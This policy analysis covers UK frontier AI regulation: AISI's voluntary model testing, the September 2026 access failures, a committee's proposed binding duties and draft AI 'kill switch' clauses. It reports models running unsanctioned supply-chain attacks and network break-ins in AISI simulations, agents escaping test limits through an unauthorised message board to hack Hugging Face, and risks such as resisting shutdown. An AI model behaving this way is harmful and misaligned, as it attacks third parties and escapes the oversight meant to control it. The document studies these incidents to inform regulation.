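The government's best evidence is that AISI has tested some of the world's strongest models without any legal power to demand them. OpenAI wrote in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (OpenAI, 2025) that it was among the first companies to make voluntary agreements of this kind. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is AISI's American counterpart.

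OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is a well-documented case. AISI tested whether the model would attack targets outside its instructions when asked only to complete a cyber security exercise. AI systems had recently done this in real tests. AISI used a tool in which other language models simulate the surroundings, so that nothing the model did could reach a real system, and it switched off the filters that normally block such activity.

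The AI Security Institute (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* that the model carried out a range of unauthorised attacks, more often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people's programs rely on. GPT-6 Astra created fake identities and pushed such code into simulated open-source projects. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that the model ran these attacks in 29.2% of the simulations. The filters were off, so the figure measures what the model will try rather than how often it would succeed for a customer.

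OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published on the day of release, has separate sections on AISI's tests of the model's alignment and of how easily people can monitor it. AISI published its own account of the attack simulations 25 days later. A company that feared outside scrutiny would probably not have given the institute this much freedom, so the case counts in favour of cooperation.

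In another test, AISI built a simulated corporate network called Zero Energy without planting a way in. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, 2026) described it as a test of whether models can find and exploit a route into a well-designed network on their own. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. No security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out. AISI published the result on 1 December, when the public could already use the model, so it is better evidence that AISI can test models in depth than that it gave any warning before release.

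There is less public evidence about what developers changed as a result. According to NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, OpenAI and Anthropic described concrete security improvements in 2025 that followed testing by CAISI in partnership with AISI. AISI also described working with companies to find and fix weaknesses in their systems. These accounts come from the companies and their testers, who all have an interest in showing that the arrangement works. The accounts also make it hard to separate AISI's contribution from CAISI's.

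The improvements were also ones that developers want anyway, since a company loses nothing by learning about a security hole and closing it. Cooperation is harder when a finding is a reason to postpone a profitable launch. The launch of Fable 5, which a peer complained about in June, may be an example.

### When access failed

Most of the developers that made the Bletchley Park agreement were slow from the start to provide the access they had promised. The failures of September 2026 were more worrying because they came after nearly three years of cooperation and involved companies that had been working closely with AISI.

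On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cyber security and the life sciences, without first giving AISI access. AISI had tested an earlier Mythos model that spring, and this was the first time Anthropic had left it out of testing before a release, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026). Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested GPT-6 Astra. Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that some people in Britain feared only Washington would review frontier AI.

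Anthropic and OpenAI released three more models on 22 September: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and its stated purpose was to secure American systems before partners saw the models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, took the request to cover the three models released on 22 September.

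A senior US official said the request was made "Because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). That is hard to reconcile with AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra before its release three weeks earlier, unless the US government had already finished its own review. Either way, British ministers evidently could not rely on knowing what the American rule was.

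On 11 October, almost six weeks after the launch of Mythos 5.1, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. The newspaper credited lobbying by Narayan. The next day, Narayan told Parliament about talks with the US government and the companies, including at a gathering of developers at Dumfries House in Scotland and at the UN General Assembly in New York.

Ministers can fairly cite the restoration as a success for diplomacy. The obstacle was the US government, and if Britain had had a law, Anthropic would have had to choose between a legal duty in the UK and a request from the White House. It is not obvious that it would have followed the British law. The restoration also came sooner than Parliament could have passed a bill on the normal timetable, although it can pass an emergency bill in days.

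But the episode weakens Reynolds's warning that Britain could lose access if it passed a law, because Britain lost access without one. The voluntary system did not protect AISI's access, and the same administration could change its mind again. A British law might still make such a loss more likely or longer.

### Whether Britain has already banned superintelligence

At Labour's conference in the autumn, Narayan gave a different reason for not legislating. He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said it lacks the energy and data centres "to build superintelligence in this country", and that copyright law makes it "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model" using the transformer, the design behind most such models.

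Lawyers quoted in Breese's article disagreed about the law. John Buyers, a partner at the firm CMS, thought Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". Developers may train a model in Britain on material they own or have licensed. The practical obstacle is that rights to very large collections of text and images are difficult and expensive to get. A developer that copies without permission may infringe copyright, but this is unlikely to be a crime. The owners of the material normally have to sue.

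The British courts have not settled how copyright applies to training either. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing said they have come closest in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which develops an image generator. Getty dropped its training claim because it accepted that there was no evidence the training took place in the United Kingdom.

Copyright is a poor substitute for a ban. A court might order an infringing developer to stop, but only if a copyright owner learned of the copying, sued and won. A company that can afford to build a frontier model might also be able to afford licences. A developer could also start from an existing open-weight model and improve it with methods that need little new copyrighted text. Copyright law would treat a harmless chatbot and a superintelligent system the same way, because it applies to copying regardless of what a model can do.

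If ministers had won the 2025 copyright dispute, their opt-out scheme would have removed much of the legal barrier that Narayan later relied on.

His point about infrastructure is probably right for now, but the obstacle is a shortage that investors could ease by building more data centres and power stations, and the government wants more of both. Alex Sobel's bill, by contrast, would prohibit the development of superintelligence in Britain and require the government to monitor and restrict possible precursors. Even that bill would not stop anyone from building it in the United States or China, where, as Reynolds says, the strongest models are made.

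## The case for a binding law on frontier developers

*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by Liam Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, makes the fullest case for legislation. It begins with economics, where the committee and ministers agree. Using OECD estimates, the committee said AI could add up to £38 billion to output each year and make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. It argued that Britain will get these gains only if people trust AI enough to use it, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust. AI agents had broken out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards.

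The estimates concern what AI might do for productivity, so they cannot show that regulation would speed up adoption, though it may. The committee's argument about who should decide is stronger. It wrote that decisions about which risks society should accept must ultimately rest with the government, which answers to Parliament. Under the Seoul commitments, each developer decides what risk is intolerable. Someone who thinks the developers have chosen well could still object that no British authority can overrule them.

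The committee also partly answered the business secretary's point that Britain needs the newest models for its defence. It noted that using AI to find software weaknesses protects essential services only when someone can identify the affected systems and install a fix. Access to the best models is therefore less useful to a country that is slow to repair its systems.

### The ten gaps

The committee identified ten things missing from the British framework:

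1. **Harms and thresholds:** there is no agreed definition of the harms to prevent or the level of risk that is too high.
2. **Model access:** no authority has a statutory power to obtain a model for testing.
3. **Verification:** developers' safety claims do not have to pass an independent check.
4. **Internal use:** controls are too weak on how developers train a model, contain it and use it themselves before release.
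5. **Safety evidence:** a developer need not produce evidence that a model is safe before releasing it.
6. **Incidents:** developers have no general duty to report them.
7. **Power to stop:** the authorities lack powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment.
8. **Irreversible release:** safeguards are insufficient for models that a developer cannot take back.
9. **Liability:** people harmed by AI lack adequate ways to hold someone responsible and get redress.
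10. **Whistleblowers:** employees who report dangers lack sufficient protection.

Several of these gaps depend on the first, because an authority can hardly judge a developer's safety evidence, or justify stopping a launch, until someone has said how much risk is too much. Three of the gaps sound alike, but filling them would create different duties. A right of access lets officials run their own tests, a duty to produce safety evidence requires the developer to do the work, and verification has an outsider check that work.

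The gap on irreversible release mainly concerns open-weight models. In a September 2024 paper, the Tony Blair Institute judged that open release had so far been good for research and innovation, and wanted a high standard of evidence before any limits. But it expected open release to become a bigger problem as capabilities rose and training costs fell.

A second parliamentary inquiry had raised similar points about liability two months earlier. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) discusses uncertain legal liability and the difficulty of identifying what caused a harm. Someone harmed by an AI system may not know whether to blame the company that built the model, the one that adapted it or the one that used it.

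A frontier law would help whistleblowers even if it had no provisions about them. British employment law already protects workers who report a crime, a danger to health and safety, or a breach of a legal obligation. But an employee who reveals that a company skipped its safety tests has not reported a breach if the law did not require the tests. The business committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. Most people in their position, however, work in the United States, where a British Act would do little to protect them.

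To close the gaps, the committee proposed five complementary approaches: targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm is the most ambitious because, unlike specific rules, it can cover dangers that Parliament did not foresee. In a Commons debate in December 2025, a speaker pointed out that the Online Safety Act 2023 had omitted deepfake pornography, which Parliament was only then addressing in another bill, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025). However, developers would not know exactly what a general duty required until a regulator issued guidance or a court decided a case.

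### Access before release

AISI's supporters and critics mostly agree that its testing is useful. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credited AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but said its way of working was under threat because it relies on developers' goodwill. The events of September 2026 had just shown how quickly that goodwill, or the US government's, could fail.

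A statutory power would let a British authority require a developer to provide a model for testing before release and penalise a refusal. The hard part is deciding how much access to require. Some tests only involve sending the model questions through the interface that customers use. Others may need the training data or the weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. The Tony Blair Institute warned that companies worry about espionage and leaks, and that asking for too much could encourage other governments to demand the same. It wanted a clear justification for each deeper level of access.

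The institute also suggested that Britain should not repeat tests already done by another country that had signed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. This would reduce the burden on companies, and it might suit a White House that wants to test American models first. But Britain would depend on American results for American models, just when ministers most needed their own assessment. Britain could compromise by accepting foreign results for routine tests and keeping the right to run other tests itself.

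Access is also where the ministers' objection applies most directly, since a developer could avoid the duty by keeping the model out of Britain.

### Training and use inside the company

A law that applied only at release would miss some recent incidents, including one in which agents caused harm during a test. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the test's limits by communicating through an unauthorised message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, described the incident in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a letter to the AI minister.

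The AI Security Institute also warned in October, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that risks were now emerging earlier, during development, and that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage them. Developers use unreleased models to help build the next ones, so a company could run its most capable system for months before any duty tied to release took effect.

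The committee wanted stronger controls on training and internal deployment, and enforceable containment. To write such controls into law, Parliament would need a trigger that applies before anyone knows what the finished model can do. One candidate is the number of calculations used in training. The Tony Blair Institute noted in 2024 that the EU's AI Act set a threshold of 10^25 calculations and an American executive order set one of 10^26. California's proposed law had used a training cost of $100 million. Each measure is easier to check than capability, but a small model trained for a harmful purpose could fall below all three thresholds. The institute expected regulators to need a combination of measures that they could update.

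Enforcement is a bigger problem. An inspector can test a released model from London, but needs to see a company's internal systems to check how it contains an unreleased one, and most of those systems are in the United States. On 30 November Andy Burnham suggested that independent experts might be embedded in AI laboratories, which would deal with this if the companies and the US government agreed.

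Voluntary arrangements already allow some outside scrutiny, but the public sees only part of the result. In the same exchange, Byrne complained to Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence about the company's use of AI. METR, an independent evaluator that had seen internal data, wrote in its November assessment that Anthropic withheld the material on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That is a reasonable ground for keeping it from competitors but a poor one for keeping it from a government. An Act could require developers to give an unredacted version to officials bound to secrecy.

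### Reporting incidents

In her letter, Onwurah asked the minister what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the one at Hugging Face, and whether he thought them adequate. She also asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether the government was considering statutory requirements.

Existing duties cover parts of the problem. Data protection law, for example, requires organisations to report many breaches of personal data within 72 hours. But an agent can escape a test without touching any personal data, and the company that built it may be the only one that knows how it got out. The committee found that developers have no duty to report such incidents.

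An Act would have to define which incidents developers must report. If it covered only actual damage, officials would not hear about an escape that staff stopped in time, which might be their best warning, but if it covered every odd test result, they would receive thousands of trivial reports. Aviation authorities have long collected reports of near misses as well as accidents. A frontier law could require developers to report a short list of events whether or not they cause damage, such as an agent leaving its test environment or a model gaining access to a system without permission.

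Figures on attacks do not fill the gap. Burnham told MPs that public bodies and companies had reported more AI-assisted cyber attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, in November than in the previous six months combined (Byrne). This suggests a rapid rise, although some of it may come from people becoming better at recognising AI's involvement. The reports also come from the organisations under attack, which often cannot tell which model the attacker used or how the attacker got past its safeguards.

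Reporting is probably the easiest of the four duties to justify. It would not delay a launch or require a developer to hand over its weights. Both Burnham and President Trump's AI task force have called on developers to report incidents, so a British duty to do so would be hard to portray as an attack on American companies. Its main weakness is that developers decide what to report, so the authority receiving the reports would need some power to question them and inspect their records.

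### The power to stop

The seventh gap is the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The proposed emergency shutdown of data centres would be for a crisis already under way. A regulator with the power to restrict or halt deployment could act earlier, for example by refusing to let a developer launch a model whose safeguards AISI had just defeated.

A power to block launches would need a legal test. If the regulator could block a product on suspicion alone, it might do great commercial damage by mistake, but if it had to prove future harm, it would almost never act in time. Product safety law offers a middle course. An authority can suspend sales for a limited period while it investigates, and the company can appeal. The regulator could also restrict a launch instead of blocking it, for instance by requiring the developer to supply a dangerous cyber tool only to vetted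 customers.

The Tony Blair Institute thought it would be hard for Britain to block a release globally without international coordination, and that slowing a model's deployment only in Britain would do little for safety. This is right about dangers that can arise anywhere, such as an attacker abroad using the model against a British hospital, but less convincing about harms that depend on British organisations relying on the model. The institute still concluded that the government would need "levers to intervene" where the risk of harm was high enough, even if it rarely used them.

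### Rival designs

The Tony Blair Institute's design was much narrower than the committee's. It would have placed binding risk-management and reporting duties only on well-resourced developers of highly capable models, and left most other uses of AI to existing regulators with more money and expertise. Contributors to the paper included Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and policy directors at Microsoft and Meta, though they did not necessarily endorse every point.

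Part of the institute's case for restraint is now out of date. In September 2024 it wrote that the cyber, biological and national security risks from frontier systems were too limited to justify a restrictive approach. In later AISI testing, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated corporate network on every attempt. The institute's advice on flexible drafting is still sound, as is its warning that not every Seoul commitment translates easily into law.

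Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, proposed a broader law in his private member's bill, the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill. It would have created an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators and look for gaps between them. Businesses that develop or use AI would have had to designate an AI officer and admit accredited auditors. Anyone training AI would have had to give the authority a record of the third-party data and intellectual property used. These rules would have applied to a bank or a recruitment firm as well as a frontier developer, but they included no special duty to submit the most powerful models for testing. In June 2026 a speaker in the Lords was still calling for a "cross-sector, principles-based, outcomes-focused" bill (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

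The Joint Committee on Human Rights also wanted a law for the whole economy. It sought an oversight body "with teeth" covering the entire AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). Its 20 recommendations included due diligence duties for developers and the organisations that use their systems, and a ban on AI that infers people's emotions (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). The law would impose heavier obligations for more dangerous uses, a structure that Heaton (2026), in *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose*, likened to the EU's AI Act.

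Campaigners have gone furthest by proposing a ban on superintelligent AI. ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from such systems, drafted Alex Sobel's bill to ban them. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* covers developing, deploying and operating them. Private members' bills very rarely become law, as Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* pointed out, so for now the bill is mainly a way to gather support.

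| Design | Before training | Before release | After an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Accept controls on training and containment | Give access for testing; provide safety evidence for independent checks | Report it; restrict or halt deployment if ordered |
| Tony Blair Institute | Assess and manage risks, building on the Seoul commitments | Same duties, with thresholds and tests set later | Report it |
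| Lord Holmes's bill | Account for the data and intellectual property used | Label products; admit accredited auditors | No specific duty |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights | Carry out due diligence | Be open about how the system works | Answer to a single AI regulator |
| ControlAI | Do not develop superintelligence; accept monitoring of related work | Deployment prohibited | Operation prohibited |

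The committee's design would make the most difference to the developer that turns down AISI's request a month before launch. Lord Holmes's auditors might examine the company's processes, but they might lack AISI's skill in attacking a model. Sobel's bill would affect the launch only if the model counted as superintelligence or came close enough to face restrictions.

### A separate regulator or a stronger AISI

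Binding duties need a body to enforce them. In a briefing, ControlAI called for AISI to become an independent regulator with authority to set and enforce safety standards for frontier models. AISI already has the staff and the testing tools, so Parliament could give it legal powers without building a new organisation.

The argument for keeping the two apart is that developers might talk less freely to AISI if it could fine them. The business committee credited the institute's success to voluntary cooperation and its ability to attract talent, and wanted to protect both. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described AISI as treading a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder. AISI has told developers that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and wants to help industry agree technical standards.

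A separate regulator would need its own experts, though, and there are not many. Without people as good as AISI's technical staff, it would be unable to challenge the companies it supervised, but hiring 30 of AISI's hundred or so would leave Britain with two weaker bodies. The Tony Blair Institute expected a new regulatory function to take several years to set up, which is a long time when cyber capabilities are growing so fast.

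Lord Harper, a Conservative former minister, praised AISI in a speech to the Lords in June. He said that existing regulators should apply common principles and that he did not support a single AI regulator (Parallel Parliament, 2026). But sector regulators do not examine general-purpose models before release.

The Tony Blair Institute suggested separating monitoring from enforcement. AISI would develop tests, monitor developers' compliance and publish its findings, but would not impose penalties. Ministers could do that using AISI's evidence until Parliament settled on a permanent regulator. The institute cited a precedent in health data, where the National Data Guardian gives independent guidance and the Information Commissioner's Office holds the regulatory powers.

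This would save expertise but would not fully preserve trust. A company that knows AISI's findings could lead to a fine will treat AISI with some of the caution it would show a regulator, no matter which body issues the fine. Ministers would also be deciding whether to fine companies whose investment they were trying to attract, and the institute itself warned that enforcement could become politicised.

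The better permanent arrangement seems to be a small regulator that makes the legal decisions and commissions its technical work from AISI. It would need lawyers and investigators more than people who can break into a model, so it would compete less with AISI for staff. The Act could let AISI run some research tests in confidence, while requiring it to pass on evidence of serious danger. Developers might become less candid, but a duty to disclose would make the government less dependent on their candour.

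Either body would need protection from the companies as well as from ministers. In her letter, Onwurah also raised the case of Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, who had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, the government's agency for ambitious research. She called this a clear conflict of interest. People with the right expertise will keep moving between government and a few companies, so an Act that created a regulator should include rules on officials' outside jobs and on the work they may take after leaving.

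### Public opinion and the government's answer

In a survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, 88% of people wanted the government to be able to halt dangerous AI products. This supports the power to stop more directly than it supports any other part of the committee's programme. The survey doesn't show how many people would still want that power if it meant losing the newest models, which is the choice ministers say the country faces. It also doesn't help to choose between a separate regulator and a stronger AISI. The Ada Lovelace Institute has called the government's approach "increasingly out of step with public attitudes", a phrase quoted in the Lords debate in June, but the institute is also a critic of that approach.

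The government once accepted the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's central premise that AI-specific legislation was required. It did so in its reply to an earlier report by the committee, where it also promised to publish a consultation shortly, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

The government has not yet formally answered *Guardrails for growth*, but ministers have responded to parts of it in public. Burnham's four principles for global guardrails overlap with the gaps on internal controls, incident reporting and verification. He said his statement drew on conversations with leading AI companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed. If so, at least some developers might accept binding rules, so they would be less likely to all leave the British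 market over a modest law.

Jonathan Reynolds rejected compulsory testing more definitely. Unless the formal response reverses this, it rules out much of what the committee wants on access and verification. He did not reject a duty to report incidents in the same way. According to Constantin, Byrne maintains that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

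## The case for writing emergency powers in advance

Parliament could decide in advance what ministers may do in an AI emergency, even if it never regulates frontier developers. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued for this in *Preparing for AI security incidents*, a September 2025 paper with 34 proposals. It warned that ministers who turn to old statutes in a crisis may find that the powers in them have no practical effect.

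An emergency order could fail in two ways. A court might decide that an Act written for floods or strikes does not let a minister order a company to stop running a model. Or the order might be lawful but useless, because the company has never worked out how to stop the model without cutting off its other customers, or because nobody on duty can tell whether the caller is a government official. Emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act might solve the legal problem quickly, but they could not supply equipment or trained staff that nobody had arranged beforehand. The practical problem is therefore the better reason to legislate early.

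### Alex Sobel's clause

In June 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, whose separate bill would ban superintelligence, proposed adding "last-resort powers" to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Computer Weekly called the proposal a "kill switch" and reported that ControlAI backed it. Eleven other MPs signed it: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. They included John McDonnell, from Labour's left, and George Freeman, a former Conservative science minister. The full text is in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

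The clause would have let ministers make regulations giving a Secretary of State, a senior minister, the power to order shutdowns. Ministers would not have had that power until they made the regulations, and a government that disliked the idea could have chosen never to make them. It would still have had to report to Parliament every six months on what might cause an AI emergency, including hostile states, autonomous cyber attacks and superintelligent AI.

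Before ordering a shutdown, the minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe all of the following:

- something had compromised the security or operation of at least one of the computer systems that essential activities rely on;
- an AI system deployed by a data centre had caused this or contributed to it, whether or not a person was controlling the system;
- the compromise posed a "catastrophic risk", meaning that it was reasonably likely to lead to large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life.

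This legal test was narrower than the phrase "AI emergency" suggests. It required a compromise to have already happened, so an alarming result from testing a model would not have met it. An attack with an AI-designed pathogen would not have met it either, unless the attack also involved a breach of computer systems. The AI system also had to be available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. The clause might therefore not have covered a model that escaped from a developer's laboratory before release, although escapes from tests were among the incidents that made people want such a power.

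One minister could have ordered a shutdown without approval from a court, Parliament or a technical body such as AISI. The order could have covered particular AI systems or whole data centres. Within seven days the minister would have had to give Parliament a report with reasons, and take reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. But the clause did not require a vote on continuing the shutdown or limit how long it could last.

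The duties on data centre operators were the most practical part. The regulations would have had to require operators to install the equipment needed to obey an order, keep a secure line to the minister, and hold regular exercises. Before restarting after a shutdown, an operator would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another.

Failing in any of these duties would have been an offence. Oddly, the clause did not make it an offence to disobey the shutdown order itself. If an operator was committing an offence or seemed about to, the regulations could have let the minister close premises, turn systems off or do anything else necessary to control the risk.

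After stepping in like this, the minister would have had to give the company written notice with reasons and tell it that it could go to the High Court. The court could have confirmed, changed or cancelled the requirements, added new ones, or ordered compensation. But these protections applied only to the enforcement measures, so the clause gave better protection to a company suspected of an offence than to one that obeyed a shutdown order at once. The company that obeyed would have had no special right of appeal and would have needed judicial review, the ordinary procedure for challenging unlawful government decisions.

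### The version in the House of Lords

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, and Baroness Kidron, who sits in the Lords without a party, proposed their own version that summer. Their text, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), copies most of Sobel's wording but makes several changes.

The largest change is that AI providers, meaning anyone who deploys AI systems on a substantial scale, would share the duties that Sobel placed on data centre operators. This makes sense because the company running a model usually knows better than the data centre operator how to stop it. An operator may be able to cut the power to a rack of computers without knowing which model is running on them or whether the provider has another copy elsewhere.

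The Lords version also has a broader trigger, covering a compromise caused by any AI system operating from data centres, even one not available to the public. An escaped laboratory model could therefore count. The minister could shut down the data centre running it, but could not order the shutdown of the model itself, because the power over AI systems still covers only those in wide use.

Sobel's clause set no penalty for the offence. The peers proposed up to two years in prison, an unlimited fine or both. The threat of prison is limited, because most operators and providers are companies and the clause does not extend the offence to their directors.

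When the drafters added a subsection on penalties, they also broke some of the cross-references. The duty to give written notice and explain the right to go to court now refers to the subsection on prison terms instead of the one on closing premises and turning systems off. If the clause is read literally, the main protection for companies would never apply. A drafter could easily fix this, and a court might read the clause as the drafters plainly intended, but it would be better to settle the question before an emergency.

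Clement-Jones called the powers a "vital safety net" that would stop a runaway system before it could compromise critical national infrastructure, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026). But his clause, like Sobel's, applies only once at least one relevant system has been compromised, so at best it could stop the damage from spreading.

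The two peers also wanted to prevent emergencies. Kidron tabled a list of "red lines" that AI products covered by the cyber rules must be incapable of crossing, such as resisting shutdown, copying themselves in ways that threaten data, or helping terrorists attack infrastructure. AISI would have to assess and approve each product before its release in Britain. This would let the institute block launches, a power that a peer had asked for in June. Developers would find the standard very hard to meet, because testers can hardly prove that a model will never do something dangerous, even though they can show when it does. Clement-Jones separately proposed giving AISI powers over standards, inspection and enforcement.

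### How the government responded

The Commons debated Sobel's clause on 16 June. He described data centres as the warehouse-like buildings on which almost all digital activity depends, and pointed out that the government can regulate the ones in Britain. He said Greater London is Europe's largest data centre market. The debate is in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

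MPs voted on three amendments to the bill that day. They voted 255 to 77 against the first, which would have required a strategy for reducing dependence on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The Commons did not add Sobel's clause to the bill, so Clement-Jones and Kidron had to propose it again in the Lords.

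The Cabinet Office publicly rejected the idea on 11 September. It said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd (2026) in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*. A spokesperson told the BBC that if Britain blocked access to a model, people elsewhere could still develop or misuse it. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which quotes the BBC's story, noted that the proposal could still go through Parliament but was unlikely to become law.

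The peers also faced a procedural obstacle. They had tabled the clause for a Grand Committee, a committee stage in which the Lords do not vote and can change a bill only if nobody present objects. Because the government opposed the clause, it could be added only by a vote at a later stage.

The government's position has been unclear since then. In October it tabled its own AI clause, which reaches companies anywhere in the world, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). On 30 November, Andy Burnham called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). A government can support that principle and still think a British switch is badly designed, but it would help to know which emergency orders ministers do want the power to give.

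### Why Parliament might decide beforehand

The main argument for settling these powers early is legitimacy. Before an emergency, MPs can argue about what counts as a catastrophe, who should confirm it and how soon a company can get to court, but during one they are likely to accept whatever ministers propose. In March 2020 ministers ordered England's first Covid lockdown under a 1984 public health Act. Most MPs supported the lockdown, but the Commons did not vote on the regulations until May, after people had lived under them for weeks.

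Companies would benefit too. A data centre operator that receives an unexpected order from a minister will ask its lawyers whether it has to obey and whether its customers can sue if it does. The operator could settle both questions in advance if the power were already in an Act. Neither version of the clause protects operators from claims by their customers, though, and that protection would make it easier for them to obey quickly.

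Parliament could instead wait and pass an emergency law when it needs one. It passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 in less than a week. That might be fast enough for an AI emergency that builds slowly, such as a series of attacks over a month. It would be too slow for a sudden one. In AISI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in to a simulated corporate network took a little over five hours. Waiting would also mean facing the emergency without the secure lines, equipment and practice that the clause would have required.

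If Parliament decides early, it may prepare for the wrong emergency. Both versions were drafted with cyber attacks in mind, partly because they were amendments to a cyber security bill, so an AI-designed pathogen would probably fall outside the powers. Ministers would still have the Civil Contingencies Act for such cases. A specific power would therefore add to the Act's general powers, provided Parliament made clear that it did not replace them.

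A minister would also need to know that AI was behind an incident. Another amendment before the Commons in June would have required the national team that handles cyber incidents to send AISI technical information within 72 hours of finding that an incident materially involved AI. That information would help investigators but would often arrive too late for a decision on a shutdown. Neither version of the clause requires the minister to consult AISI, the part of government best placed to judge whether a model is behaving dangerously.

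### Abuse of the power

A minister who can switch off data centres could also take a news site offline or ruin a company. The test of reasonable grounds offers some protection because a court can examine the minister's grounds, and the report to Parliament would make it hard to keep a shutdown secret. But the lack of a time limit is a serious flaw, because a shutdown could outlast the danger and the company would have to persuade the minister or a judge to end it.

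Neither version requires the minister to show that a shutdown is necessary and proportionate, or to consider a less drastic order first. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that the government's amendments to the same bill do set that test for some national security directions. Human rights law would require proportionality in many cases anyway, but an official drafting an order in a hurry is more likely to apply the test if it is written into the power itself.

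Parliament could add an independent check on emergency AI shutdowns by copying a rule from surveillance law. When a minister issues an urgent interception warrant, a senior judge must review it within three working days, and the warrant lapses if the judge refuses to approve it. Under the same rule, a minister could still order an AI shutdown within minutes, but would need a judge's approval within three working days to keep it in force.

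Opponents of the clause also need to compare it with the powers ministers would otherwise use. The Civil Contingencies Act is much broader, although it has limits too. If a minister was determined to act, a narrow power limited by a judge and a deadline might well be safer than a general one. Critics could fairly reply that ministers use specific powers more readily because doing so seems less extraordinary.

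### Hospitals and banks in the same data centre

Switching off a data centre could do the kind of harm the power is meant to prevent. Many organisations rent space on the same computers, so an order aimed at one AI system could also take down hospital records or card payments. In the June debate, Chi Onwurah cited the competition regulator's estimate that Amazon and Microsoft together hold 70% to 80% of the public cloud market. She said the government does not track how much it depends on them, though she had been asking for seven years. A minister might therefore sign an order without knowing which public services it would stop.

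The clause does allow a narrower order against an AI system alone, which a sensible minister would normally prefer. Whether that is possible depends on how the provider has arranged its computers. This is a good argument for the exercises, which would show whether a company can isolate a model and which customers would lose service if it cannot. A hospital could then arrange a backup before it needed one. But the drafters could also have allowed the minister to shut down a whole data centre only when no narrower order would work, and required operators to keep a list of customers whose failure would endanger lives.

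The clause rightly requires checks before a restart, because a hasty one might let the same attack begin again. But every extra hour matters to a hospital waiting to get its records back. Parliament could let operators restore service to essential customers first and leave the AI system switched off until the investigation ends.

The shutdown equipment could itself become a target, because a line that lets a minister stop British data centres would be very attractive to a hostile state. In the same June debate, MPs worried about kill switches hidden in imported Chinese equipment, and one described the alarm in Norway and Denmark over buses that someone might disable from abroad. Instead of operating a remote switch, the line could carry an authenticated message to staff, who would shut the data centres down themselves. This would take longer but be much harder to hijack, and the clause would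 allow either method.

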